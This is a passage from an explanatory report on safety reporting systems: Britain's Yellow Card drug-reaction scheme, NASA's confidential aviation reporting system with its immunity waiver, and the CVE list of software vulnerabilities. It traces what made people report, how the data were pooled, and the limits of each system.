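The big rise in reports came after 1975, and the prescription pad was only one cause. In January 1975 the committee had warned doctors about practolol, a heart drug that damaged the eyes and skin, and a new safety bulletin began at about the same time. Practolol probably reminded doctors why the cards existed. The pad helped by reaching them when they were already thinking about drugs.

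In 1986, the organisers also put the card itself into prescription pads and the national formulary, the reference book that doctors use to look up drugs. Reports from all sources rose from 12,652 to 15,527 that year. Bem, Breckenridge and colleagues (1988), in *Review of yellow cards (1986)*, attributed much of the increase to doctors using these cards. Doctors already knew about the scheme and had free postage, but they had lacked a card within reach.

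Local contact also helped. In the 1980s the committee opened regional centres in hospitals, where specialists in drug treatment taught colleagues about reporting, asked for missing details and told senders what their reports had shown. Reporting rates were higher in the areas they served. The TSO review nevertheless recommended that all cards go straight to the national regulator, which would send copies to the centres. Two members of its steering committee disagreed because they thought doctors reported more when writing to somebody local.

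The number of reports is also a poor guide to how much harm drugs are doing. Hansard (2004) lists 18,482 reports for 1999, 33,151 for 2000 and 21,466 for 2001. The peak coincided with a campaign to vaccinate every British child against meningitis C. Millions of extra doses and considerable public attention would produce more reports even if the vaccine was very safe.

### What a few thousand reports could find

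The early cards helped expose liver damage from two drugs, benziodarone, a treatment for angina, and ibufenac, a painkiller for arthritis. Both left the British market in the 1960s. Jaundice is well suited to detection in a small dataset because it is easy to see and uncommon in people who are otherwise fairly well, so a handful of similar reports about one new drug will stand out.

Yellow cards could not show how much the contraceptive pill raised the risk of blood clots, because young women occasionally have clots without taking the Pill and nobody fills in a card about those. Inman and the epidemiologist Martin Vessey therefore ran a separate study. They traced women who had died of clots and compared the proportion who had been taking the Pill with the proportion among living women of similar age.

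Inman and his colleagues could use the cards to answer a narrower question about dose. Every woman in these reports was taking the Pill, and different brands contained different amounts of oestrogen. They compared each dose's share of the clot reports with its share of sales. If high-dose brands had half the sales but two-thirds of the reports, for example, they would have twice as many reports per user as low-dose brands. Underreporting does not affect this comparison if doctors report the same fraction of clots, such as one in ten, for every brand. The high-dose brands had a larger share of the reports than of sales, and in December 1969 the committee sent every doctor a leaflet about oestrogen in the Pill.

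Other early successes were less clear. In 1980 an MP asked where the first suspicions had come from for each of the 14 groups of drugs covered by yellow leaflets. Hansard records the answer that medical journals had mentioned the reaction in all 14 cases before the cards gave adequate indication of a hazard. The cards then supplied useful confirmation. They did better among the 22 products discussed in the committee's bulletin, 7 of which had appeared before any known mention in a journal. Counting leaflets probably understates what the cards achieved, because a drug withdrawn by its maker, as ibufenac was, no longer needs a warning leaflet.

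For its first 16 years, the scheme often picked up side effects only after journals had described them. This may be partly because doctors notice what they have been told to look for. A doctor has to suspect that a heart drug can damage the eyes before reporting it on a card, and until a journal article appears, a patient with sore eyes may go to an optician instead.

### Ten countries pool their reports

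Inman's work on oestrogen used reports from Sweden and Denmark as well as Britain. A wider exchange had already begun through the World Health Organization (WHO). The British committee joined its pilot project in 1967, and the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring began in 1968 with ten member countries. Lagerlund, Strese and colleagues (2020) note in *WHODrug* that all ten already had national systems.

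This largely removed the cold start problem. Each country had set up its own register for its own reasons and would have kept it whether or not the others took part. It already had the reports, so to join the programme it only had to send copies in a common form. In return, each member could consult the reports of all the others. A country that joined in the first year gained access to nine other collections, while the first doctor to post a yellow card had received no such access.

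Even with a common form, reports could list the same drug under different names. Thalidomide was called Distaval in Britain and Contergan in West Germany, so sorting reports by name would have separated them. The programme gave each active ingredient a number that linked all its trade names. This list grew into a dictionary with 38,700 drug names in 1995 and nearly 500,000 in 2019. A centre in Uppsala, Sweden, has managed the database since 1978.

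By 2019 the programme had 165 member countries. Its database, VigiBase, holds about 29 million reports, according to Henry, Santulli and colleagues (2025) in *Birth defects reporting and the use of dydrogesterone*. By comparison, Britain's Yellow Card scheme collected about 750,000 reports in its first 50 years, according to the MHRA's *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*.

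### Why a larger pool gives a clearer signal

Nobody can read 29 million reports, so drug safety officers look for drugs whose reports have an unusual mix of reactions. One common measure, the *proportional reporting ratio*, is the share of a drug's reports that mention a certain reaction, divided by the share for all other drugs.

Suppose a register holds 100 reports about a new drug and 100 about all other drugs. Liver damage appears in 20% of the reports about the new drug and 2% of the others, a ratio of 10. But the 2% comes from only two reports. If one report about the other drugs had mentioned liver damage, the ratio would have been 20, and if four had, it would have been 5.

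A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If *a* of the drug's *m* reports mention the reaction, and *b* of the *n* reports about other drugs do, the usual approximation starts from

*s* = √(1/*a* − 1/*m* + 1/*b* − 1/*n*).

The 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by *e*^(1.96*s*) to the ratio multiplied by it. In the example, *s* is 0.73, so the interval is about 2.4 to 42. The drug might be only slightly suspicious, or it might be alarming. The table shows how the interval narrows as the register grows while the ratio stays at 10.

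| Liver reports for the drug | Liver reports for all other drugs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 2.4 to 42 |
| 20 of 100 | 200 of 10,000 | 6.6 to 15 |
| 20 of 100 | 20,000 of 1,000,000 | 6.8 to 15 |
| 200 of 1,000 | 20,000 of 1,000,000 | 8.8 to 11 |

Suppose a safety system has 20 reports of liver problems in patients taking a new drug. Background reports about any other drug, even a report of a rash from penicillin, make it easier to judge whether the new drug harms the liver. Going from 100 background reports to 10,000 helps a great deal, but going from 10,000 to a million adds almost nothing, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 20 liver reports. Only more reports about the new drug can reduce that uncertainty. For a new or rarely used medicine, pooling reports across countries may be the only quick way to get them.

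The ratio also partly makes up for two gaps in the data. Nobody needs to know how many patients took the drug, because the ratio uses other reports for comparison. And if doctors report only 5% of each kind of reaction, both shares are the same as they would be with full reporting, and so is the ratio.

Doctors don't report that evenly, though. If a newspaper story about the new drug doubles its liver reports from 20 to 40, they make up 40 of its 120 reports, and the ratio rises from 10 to about 17 even though the drug's effect on the liver hasn't changed. If instead the drug also causes a common rash that adds 400 reports to the original 100, liver reports make up only 20 of 500, and the ratio falls to 2.

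Henry and colleagues' study shows how few reports can remain after a search of VigiBase. They examined whether dydrogesterone, a hormone used in fertility treatment, might cause birth defects. Of the relevant reports they found, 60 of the 145 about dydrogesterone described birth defects, compared with 141 of the 1,222 about the related hormone progesterone. The proportional reporting ratio is therefore about 3.6. Henry and colleagues used a similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, which divides 60/85 by 141/1,081 and gives 5.4, with an interval of 3.7 to 7.9.

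Parents and doctors rarely write to a regulator about a healthy baby, so this doesn't mean that 60 in 145 exposed babies had a birth defect. Ten of the dydrogesterone cases were the same genital defect, reported from the United Arab Emirates in a single year, and may have come from one attentive clinic. Henry and colleagues call the result a possible signal that needs further investigation, which is about as much as this kind of data can support.

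### Reports that never arrive

In 1980 the British government estimated that yellow cards captured about 10% of suspected reactions, and warned that the figure probably varied widely between drugs. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review found that a median of 94% went unreported, which suggests that other countries did no better. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* reports that the review drew on 43 estimates from 12 countries. For specific pairs of a drug and a serious reaction, the median unreported share was 85%, so most of these cases were missed too.

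Doctors don't reliably report even severe drug reactions. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away, is often fatal. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study that found 674 episodes over six years, of which 4% were reported to the national programme. At an Australian centre described in the same review, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions, but the figure was only 47.5% for 80 patients with severe allergic reactions to medicines other than antibiotics. The groups are small, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that the hospital matters at least as much as the severity of the reaction.

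Some of the reasons doctors didn't report side effects were simple. In 2014 the MHRA estimated that 85% of British healthcare professionals knew about the Yellow Card scheme, so about one in seven did not. The TSO review found hospitals where nobody was sure whose job it was to send the card.

Under-reporting delays detection, and the missing denominator makes it hard for regulators to decide how to respond to what they detect. Sertindole, a drug for schizophrenia, came off the British market in 1998 after yellow cards described sudden cardiac deaths. People with schizophrenia already have a raised risk of sudden death, and regulators could not tell from the cards how many of these patients would have died without the drug. In 2002, regulators allowed it back on the market with stronger warnings.

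### Does compulsion work?

British law requires drug companies to report side effects, but reporting is voluntary for doctors. The TSO review considered making it compulsory for them and rejected the idea for two reasons. Countries with compulsory reporting did not appear to have higher reporting rates, and because the scheme collects suspicions, a doctor who failed to report could always claim not to have suspected anything.

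The second argument is stronger than the first. A government that already receives plenty of voluntary reports has little reason to require them by law, so mandatory reporting may be most common where reporting was poor to begin with. A law could then raise a country's reporting rate considerably and still leave it only average. Comparing one country's reporting before and after it changes its rules is more informative than comparing countries with each other.

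In Canada, only manufacturers and importers had to report drug reactions until 2019, according to the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations* (2019). Since 16 December 2019, Vanessa's Law, named after a teenager who died after taking a prescription drug, has required hospitals to report serious drug reactions within 30 days of documenting them. Health Canada's *Evaluation of the Pharmaceutical Drugs Program* (2024), as quoted by the Canadian news site the Western Standard, found that hospitals' share of all reports rose from 1.3% to 9%, and that they reported 16,520 serious reactions after the law came into force. This increase is evidence that compulsion can raise reporting.

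Reporting started from a very low level, however. *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals* (Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues, 2024) examined the records of 500 randomly chosen patients at a heart and lung hospital in Quebec, 125 from each year from 2018 to 2021. It found 302 serious adverse events and no sign that anyone had reported any of them, before or after the law took effect. The hospital's register listed 76 reports to Health Canada for about 32,000 hospital stays in the two years after the law took effect. At the rate found in the sample, those stays would have included roughly 19,000 serious events, so the hospital reported about 0.4% of them.

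That figure probably makes the hospital's reporting look worse than it was. Lavallée and colleagues counted any harm to a patient on medication as an adverse event unless there was proof of another cause, while staff would have reported only harms they blamed on a drug. Most of the period after the law also fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. But even if only one in ten of these events was a true drug reaction, the hospital would have failed to report about 96% of those reactions.

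Other countries also have under-reporting, whether or not the law requires doctors to report. Swiss physicians and pharmacists have a legal duty to report, yet Strobel, Stammschulte and Beeler (2026), in *Practice, knowledge and attitude of physicians and pharmacists*, describe under-reporting there as a continuing problem. According to Sandberg, Salminen and colleagues (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, it is also a problem in Finland, where reporting is completely voluntary, unlike in the other Nordic countries. Lavallée and colleagues know of no country that enforces a legal duty to report, and a fine that doctors don't expect to pay gives them no further reason to report.

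Compelling manufacturers is more practical. When a patient or doctor complains to a company about a drug, the company has a letter, an email or a record of the phone call. An inspector can compare those files with what the company sent to the regulator, and a company that fails to report could lose its licence. *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries* reports that Canada received 22,211 domestic reports in 2010 and 96,559 in 2019. The duty on hospitals began only at the end of that period. In one year, 93.6% of reports came from those legally required to send them.

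But a company can pass on only what it has heard. Many of these compulsory reports began with a doctor or patient who chose to contact the company, and the law ensures only that the company then passes the information on. It doesn't guarantee that the report is honest. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented incidents in which companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported.

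Health authorities in British Columbia have tried to make it easier for hospitals to meet their duty to report. *Developing and implementing a new health information technology innovation* describes how many Canadian hospitals responded to Vanessa's Law with separate reporting software and campaigns urging staff to use it, although earlier experience elsewhere suggested this would achieve little. The British Columbia system, ActionADE, instead links reporting to the records clinicians use to tell one another about a patient's drug reactions. A clinician who enters a reaction there helps stop others from prescribing the patient that drug again, and the system can automatically send the report to Health Canada.

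## Why did pilots report to NASA when they would not report to their regulator?

British doctors sent their yellow cards to a committee that had no power to discipline them. American pilots in the 1970s had more to fear, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which wanted them to report their mistakes, could also fine them or suspend their licences. The FAA began asking for reports in 1975 and got few. In 1976 NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, began collecting the reports instead, and they arrived more than three times as fast.

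### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was flying on instruments towards Dulles airport, near Washington. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that height was safe. The plane hit a mountain, and all 92 people aboard died.

Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). AOPA, an American pilots' association, says United had reported the incident, but the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information.

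### The FAA asks first

In May 1975 the FAA opened a reporting programme for pilots and controllers. It offered to waive disciplinary action for any promptly reported incident, unless the case involved an accident, a crime, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The Air Line Pilots Association was sceptical and wanted a third party to handle the reports, according to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008), a blog post that reprints the agency's chronology.

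Pilots had been offered immunity before. Get the Flick also reprints an entry about a 1956 rule that gave immunity to pilots who reported near misses. The FAA made a similar offer in a study of near collisions that ran from 1968 to 1971. According to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), the immunity lasted about a year, and reports then fell so far that the study became useless. Pilots who took part also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out some of the data.

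The FAA's 1975 programme received fewer than 1,500 reports in 11 months. The FAA had already agreed in August 1975 to hand the work to NASA, whose programme started on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first three months. The monthly rate rose from under 140 to 488. These figures don't support the claim, repeated by Eisenbraun, that volume jumped "approximately tenfold", though that claim may compare NASA's intake with an earlier programme. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) states that more than 99% of NASA's reporters gave their names.

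### Why the recipient mattered

The FAA offered pilots a waiver in both years, so the waiver alone can't explain the increase. But a pilot's doubts about the FAA mattered much more when the report went to the FAA.

Suppose a pilot has strayed from an assigned altitude and a licence suspension would cost $20,000 in lost pay. In the late 1970s, about 3% of the reports NASA received concerned matters that the FAA was also pursuing, so take 3% as the chance that the FAA finds out by itself. A pilot who stays silent then faces an expected loss of 3% of $20,000, or $600. Suppose also that the pilot thinks the FAA will honour its waiver nine times in ten. If the pilot reports to the FAA, it will certainly know, so the expected loss is 10% of $20,000, or $2,000. If the pilot reports to NASA instead, the FAA does not learn of the mistake from the report. The pilot loses pay only if the FAA finds out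 some other way and then fails to honour the waiver, so the expected loss is 10% of $600, or $60.

With these figures, reporting to the FAA makes sense only for a pilot who is more than 97% sure that it will keep its word. A pilot who thinks the FAA breaks its word half the time still has reason to report to NASA, provided that NASA keeps the pilot's name secret and the form takes little effort.

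This is close to a natural experiment, since the same people were reporting the same kinds of events to a different recipient, but other things changed too. Most aviation organisations had opposed the 1975 programme. Before NASA's version began, the FAA asked them for support, and they agreed to recommend it to their members after winning changes such as the removal of airline names from the data. Their representatives also sat on an advisory committee, which *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* calls a major factor in the system's success because its members promoted reporting within their own unions. Some of the increase probably came from this endorsement. But the pilots' union had asked for a third party, so the FAA might not have won its support if it had kept the reports itself.

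### What happens to a report

NASA's version, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, still works in much the same way. A pilot fills in a form on paper or online and sends it to NASA's office in California. A strip on the form carries the pilot's name and contact details, and the rest describes what happened.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the next steps. Two analysts read each report within five working days. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, with names still attached. For other reports, an analyst may phone the pilot to clear up a detail. NASA then date-stamps the identification strip, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy. Staff remove anything else that could identify the people involved, and eventually destroy the original report. After that, NASA has no name to leak or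 hand over. The FAA says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

The returned strip is the pilot's proof of having reported. It becomes useful if the FAA learns of the event from another source, such as a controller, and opens a case. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the pilot then escapes a fine or suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
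- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still record a violation, which leaves the pilot without this protection for the next five years.

A separate federal rule bars the FAA from using the report itself as evidence, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. Reynard, who directed the system for NASA, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that this rule is essential, but that a reporting system could conceivably start without the waiver of penalties. The rule makes reporting less risky and the waiver benefits the pilot who reports, so pilots had a reason to report even while the database was empty.

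Pilots also heard back quickly. In the 1990s, each returned strip came with a thank-you letter, two blank forms and the latest issue of *CALLBACK*, a monthly bulletin of lessons from recent reports. Reynard thought most people would stop reporting if they saw no results. *CALLBACK* began in 1979 and reached its 555th issue in April 2026.

### The fight over the waiver

In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish the waiver and keep only the promise of anonymity. At the time, the waiver protected everyone involved in a reported incident, no matter who had sent the report. Bond said the FAA had completed 324 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver had blocked another 116. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

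John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee overseeing the FAA, examined the claimed damage to enforcement. About 28% of the lost cases failed because the FAA missed the 45-day deadline for asking NASA whether anyone had reported the incident. Burton blamed faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures for another 40%.

The two sides compromised. From July 1979 the waiver protected only people who had filed a report themselves, and only if the FAA had not already found them in violation. Reporting continued to grow, so the broader waiver evidently wasn't necessary. But the new rule gave each member of a crew a reason to file separately, which would raise the number of reports even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

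### More reports, but no rates

The designers expected about 2,000 reports a year. The table shows how many arrived, using figures from Billings and colleagues, Eisenbraun, *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) and NASA's briefing.

| Period | Reports | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| FAA programme, 11 months | Under 1,500 | Under 140 |
| NASA, first three months | 1,464 | 488 |
| Late 1970s, per year | About 5,500 | About 460 |
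| By 1997, per year | About 32,000 | About 2,700 |
| 2019 | 107,879 | 8,990 |
| 2020 | 65,656 | 5,471 |
| 2023 | 106,087 | 8,841 |

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports, and it said it generally received more than 10,000 a month. Some of these reports are copies that airlines forward from their own internal reporting systems.

Like the yellow card totals, these totals are a poor guide to safety. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, presumably because there were far fewer flights during the pandemic.

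In the 1980s the FAA nevertheless relied on a separate count of near collisions as a sign of safety (Moore 1987, *Aviation Safety*). An event qualified if a pilot believed it was a near miss, whatever the distance between the aircraft. After the government fired most air traffic controllers for striking in 1981, the FAA cited falling numbers as evidence that flying was still safe. A consumer group then found that many reports had never reached the database, and the FAA raised its figures from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984. Even the corrected count was a poor guide to danger, since it rose again in 1985, a year with the second-lowest number of actual mid-air collisions in two decades.

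NASA's reporters are also a self-selected group. In the 1970s, most reports from outside the airlines and the military came from professionally flown aircraft, so the data contained less information about amateur pilots. Controllers sent 34% of reports in the first three months of NASA's programme but only 3% in February 2026. They now have their own reporting programme, and the FAA's waiver for people who report to NASA does not cover controllers in that programme.

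Many pilots file mainly for protection. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a legal guide for pilots, says they often file to qualify for the waiver. Their accounts can still be useful, since a pilot seeking protection still has to describe the event. By the mid-1990s, more than 70% of reports included an admission of human error. But the waiver matters most to a pilot who thinks somebody else noticed the mistake, so the database probably overrepresents errors that a controller could see on radar compared with errors that only the crew knew about.

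### Hazards found and fixed

A single report can reveal a hazard, even though thousands of reports can't show how common it is. When analysts spot a hazard, they send an alert to whoever can fix it, because NASA has no power to do so itself. In the first three months they sent 130 alerts and got 108 replies. In 70 of the replies, the recipient said that someone was acting on the problem or had already done so. That work had begun before the alert arrived in 19 cases, but the alerts may have prompted it in the other 51. On these numbers, the FAA already knew about some of the problems that pilots reported, but not most of them, as Bond had claimed to Congress.

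One case resembled flight 514. On a moonless night near Las Vegas, a controller cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet and then gave him a heading. The pilot had to ask at least three times before learning that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report from another pilot. After this second report, it told the FAA, which changed the procedure at Las Vegas before anyone died.

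More recent fixes are often small. In 2023 an alert led Los Angeles airport to repaint and enlarge a marking that crews could miss in bad weather. Another alert revealed that pilots and controllers had charts showing different directions for the same holding pattern. NASA also credits the reports with helping to shape the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential cockpit activity during critical parts of a flight.

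Alerts are rare compared with reports. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Growth has also strained the staff, as new weather stations strained the budget at Mannheim. In an undated InvestigateWest article, the system's then director said that funding had been flat since 1997. Analysts reviewed every report but fully processed only about 20%.

### What the immunity depends on

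The FAA could offer pilots this private benefit because it already had the power to punish them. Pilots need a licence to work, and the FAA can promise not to suspend it. The agency spends no money on this promise but gives up some of its power to enforce the rules. The promise would be worth little to someone who didn't risk losing a licence or paying a fine. SAFE, a proposal for sharing reports of AI incidents, cites the NASA system, but SAFE's designers can't assume that contributors have the same reason to report.

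The waiver's value to pilots also depends on the FAA catching some violations itself. In the earlier example, reporting to NASA saved the pilot an expected $540. If the chance of the FAA finding out fell from 3% to 0.3%, the expected saving would fall to $54. Pilots would have had little reason to want the waiver without the enforcement that Bond thought it threatened.

The FAA can waive its own penalties, but it can't stop an injured passenger from suing or an airline from firing a pilot. Reynard notes that most incidents create no legal liability because nobody gets hurt, so for most reporters the FAA's penalties are the main legal risk. The system excludes accidents, which can create liability. A dataset of events that have already injured people would have to deal with lawsuits that no aviation regulator can prevent.

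NASA's independence can encourage reports even when a pilot has no penalty to be waived. A pilot who reports a confusing chart, for example, has broken no rule but may still not want the attention of the agency that controls their licence. NASA now runs a similar confidential system for railway workers, in partnership with the Federal Railroad Administration.

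## How did the CVE list of software vulnerabilities become a common reference?

In the late 1990s, many people were already recording software flaws, whereas NASA had needed to persuade pilots to describe mistakes that nobody else might know about. Companies that sold security tools kept databases of flaws, researchers posted them to mailing lists, and emergency response teams issued warnings about them. But they used different names for the same flaw, so their records were hard to combine. The list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly known flaw a single number. It opened in September 1999 with 321 entries, and contributors added more than 67,000 in the first eight and a half months of 2026.

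### Twelve names for one flaw

In the 1990s, a sample web server program called phf looked people up in a phone directory. A flaw in it let attackers run commands on the server. *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative* (Martin, Christey and Baker, 2002) lists the names that twelve organisations used for this flaw in 1998. The response team CERT called it "CA-96.06.cgi_example_code", and the mailing list Bugtraq called it "PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family".

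An administrator who received a warning from one organisation and a scan report from another had to work out whether they described the same flaw. Buyers comparing two scanners that each checked for 1,000 flaws had trouble telling whether the tools covered the same 1,000 or 2,000 different ones between them. MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the US government, ran into this problem while choosing security tools for its own network.

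Collections of software flaws existed long before CVE. Jericho, in *“The History of CVE” and A Couple of Objections*, traces them back to a 1973 list for the Multics operating system and names free and commercial databases from 1997. But there was no way to connect these collections.

David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE proposed a common list at a workshop in January 1999, according to the CVE Program's *History*. Connecting twelve databases directly takes a translation table for each pair, or 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 tables. With a common list, each database needs only one table, which matches its own names to the common ones, so the total is twelve. Adding a thirteenth database would take twelve more tables without the list and one more with it. But the list saves no work until a fourth database joins, because connecting two directly takes only one table and connecting three takes three.

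### Competitors on the board

Before publishing the list, MITRE recruited competing security vendors to help review it. In May 1999 it formed an editorial board with twelve vendors and research organisations, which went through a draft. Four security organisations had supplied information for the draft, and MITRE took the rest from mailing lists, CERT's warnings and the flaws that commercial scanners already checked for. At the launch, board members from rival companies staffed the CVE booth together at a conference full of system administrators, which Martin and colleagues thought sent a powerful message.

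CVE was an open list that companies could use without contributing, so seeding alone gave them no reason to contribute. But companies that supplied no records still helped the list spread by using its numbers. If a scanner's reports used CVE numbers, customers could look up the same flaws in every other product that used them, so each new user made the numbers more useful to the others.

MITRE still needed more flaws to number. In November 1999 it asked board members for a "top 100" of flaws missing from the list, and eight organisations sent more than 800 suggestions between them. The request was limited and let each organisation choose the flaws it cared about most.

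MITRE's next request, in 2000, was much larger because it sought copies of whole databases. The CVE Program's *2000 News* (2000) named four organisations that had provided records by 18 May and six more by 2 June. Together the donors supplied about 8,400 records.

### Why rivals gave their data

Most of the donors were reporting flaws in other companies' software, so they had little reason to fear blame, but they did risk helping their competitors. MITRE reduced that risk by limiting each entry to a name, a short description and references to discussions of the flaw. The security companies made their money from products that did things an entry could not do, such as testing a customer's computer or installing a fix.

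Users kept asking MITRE to include how serious each flaw was, which operating systems it affected and how to repair it. MITRE declined, partly because of the extra work and partly because the list would then have competed more directly with commercial databases.

In return, MITRE sent each donor a "backmap" that matched the donor's records to CVE names, so a company could add CVE numbers to its product with much less effort. MITRE also sent a "gapmap" of newly created entries that were missing from the donor's records, which could alert the company to flaws it had overlooked.

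Anyone could have made the same comparison from the public list, but it would have taken a lot of work. MITRE's software compared the words in each record with the words in every other record, giving more weight to rare words such as product names. It then showed an analyst the closest matches, typically ten, and the analyst decided which described the same flaw. The main benefit to the donor itself was being spared this work, and that benefit did not depend on how many other companies donated.

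Donors could easily hand over records in bulk, but MITRE found them hard to use. By the time of the progress report, MITRE had discarded 2,500 of the 8,400 records because they were duplicates or fell outside its definition of a flaw. Another 3,900 needed more information from the donor, usually because they were vague or had no references. MITRE had set aside 1,100 for further study, many of them about insecure settings, which vary from one system to another. The remaining 900 produced 563 "candidates", MITRE's term for proposed entries, which the board received in September 2001, more than a year after the donations.

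That is one new candidate for every 15 donated records. About 60% of the records were still waiting, compared with only a small number of the suggestions from 1999. The donors had not chosen or cleaned their records, so MITRE's analysts had to. While the analysts worked through the old flaws in the summer of 2001, MITRE was receiving 150 to 500 submissions a month, and reports of new flaws piled up. MITRE has never published the donated records, and Jericho has offered a bounty for them to see whether MITRE passed over any real flaws.

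The analysts also needed rules for what counted as one flaw. Suppose a program has three errors of the same type, all in version 2. Under the rules MITRE settled on in early 2001, they share one CVE number. If one is also in version 1, the three get two numbers, because a user of version 1 has only that error. If the errors are of three different types, they get three numbers. The board spent a year and a half revising such rules. Anyone who compares the safety of two products by CVE count is partly measuring how these rules group errors.

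### A label that sold products

From October 1999, companies could declare their products "CVE-compatible", meaning that customers could use CVE names to find information in them. At first a company only had to fill in a short form saying that its product met the requirements or that it was working towards them. MITRE posted the declaration on its website, along with an endorsement from the company if it supplied one. MITRE didn't begin testing a stricter evaluation until February 2002, so the figures in the table, from Martin and colleagues and the CVE Program, include products that did not yet comply.

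| Date | Official CVE entries | Products compatible or intended to be |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1999 | 321 | 15 |
| Spring 2000 | 700 | 30 |
| December 2000 | 1,077 | 43 |
| May 2002 | 2,032 | 81 |

Customers had several reasons to look for the label. Trade magazines comparing scanners began to mention CVE support as a desirable feature. In June 2000 a group of security experts published a list of the most critical internet threats that used 68 CVE names to identify the flaws. An administrator with a compatible scanner could check for those flaws by CVE name.

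Government buyers added to the pressure. In 2002 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended that federal agencies use CVE-compatible products where possible. In June 2004 the Defense Department's information systems agency required them for certain security applications.

Companies had made compatibility declarations for more than 50 products by July 2001, so the later federal recommendation can't explain the early growth, although companies may have expected it. MITRE had set up a council of senior officials from the agencies that funded CVE and worked with them on a policy of recommending compatible products. These agencies were also potential customers of the companies that MITRE wanted to adopt the list. Few founders of a safety dataset have sponsors with that much buying power.

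### Letting vendors assign the numbers

At first, a flaw usually got its CVE number after somebody announced it, so the announcement didn't include one. MITRE therefore let people reserve numbers in advance. It created a blank entry, the person who found the flaw put the number in the public warning, and MITRE then filled in the details. The security company BindView and a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy had issued warnings with reserved numbers by June 2000. CERT followed in August, and IBM by December.

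Reserving a number still required a request to MITRE each time. MITRE next gave some organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, pools of numbers that they could assign to flaws without a request. These authorities could be large software vendors or established intermediaries between researchers and vendors. An authority could number a flaw without telling MITRE what it was, which reduced the chance of a leak before a fix was ready. It also reduced MITRE's workload.

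A vendor could number flaws only in its own products and had to follow MITRE's rules for counting them. It also had to number flaws it considered too minor for a public warning of their own. A researcher who found a flaw in one of these vendors' products had to get the number from that vendor.

Unlike most of the early donors, software vendors were now recording faults in their own products. They probably accepted this because staying silent would not have kept the faults secret for long, since an outside researcher who finds a flaw can announce it without the vendor's cooperation. A hospital that overlooks a drug reaction seldom faces an outsider ready to publish the case. A vendor that numbers a flaw itself at least gets a say in how the record describes it. The drawback is that a vendor with a reputation to protect also helps decide what counts as a flaw in its own product.

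By August 2026 there were more than 530 numbering authorities, about a fifth of them in Europe, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). They do much of the work MITRE's analysts once did. A recently announced pilot would let selected AI companies assign CVE numbers to software flaws that their own models find, though flaws in the models themselves raise separate problems.

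### One contract

The central part of the programme still depends on one funder. MITRE runs it under a contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), CVE's only federal sponsor. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its funding was about to run out. CISA extended the contract within hours, and one of its officials later blamed the delay on an internal review of contracts. The extension was for 11 months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*, and MITRE kept the job.

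Members of Congress had seen this weakness years earlier. HSToday's *House Energy Committee Leaders Urge DHS to Reform Critical Cybersecurity Database* describes letters in which committee leaders urged the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, to replace the contract with a dedicated budget line.

After a lapse, vendors and governments might have started issuing their own numbers for new flaws, though the existing CVE numbers would have remained. That would have brought back the confusion of 1998 on a much larger scale. Systems that depend on CVE numbers include CISA's own catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

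Free riding does no harm when a company only uses CVE numbers, but it matters when someone has to pay for the office that coordinates them. Every country benefits from CVE whether or not it contributes money, and the United States has paid for it for more than 25 years. Nextgov/FCW's *EU wants to support bedrock cyber vulnerability program, top official says* (March 2026) quoted a European official who warned, "We cannot build on one contract alone". The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has taken on part of the work. It became a numbering authority in 2024 and was promoted in November 2025 to oversee other European authorities. It also runs its own vulnerability database, which uses CVE numbers.

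Other proposals would change who is in charge. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* recommends a successor called the Global Vulnerability Catalog, which governments, companies and civil society would help govern. CISA argues that it should remain the steward because breaking up or privatising the programme would erode trust.

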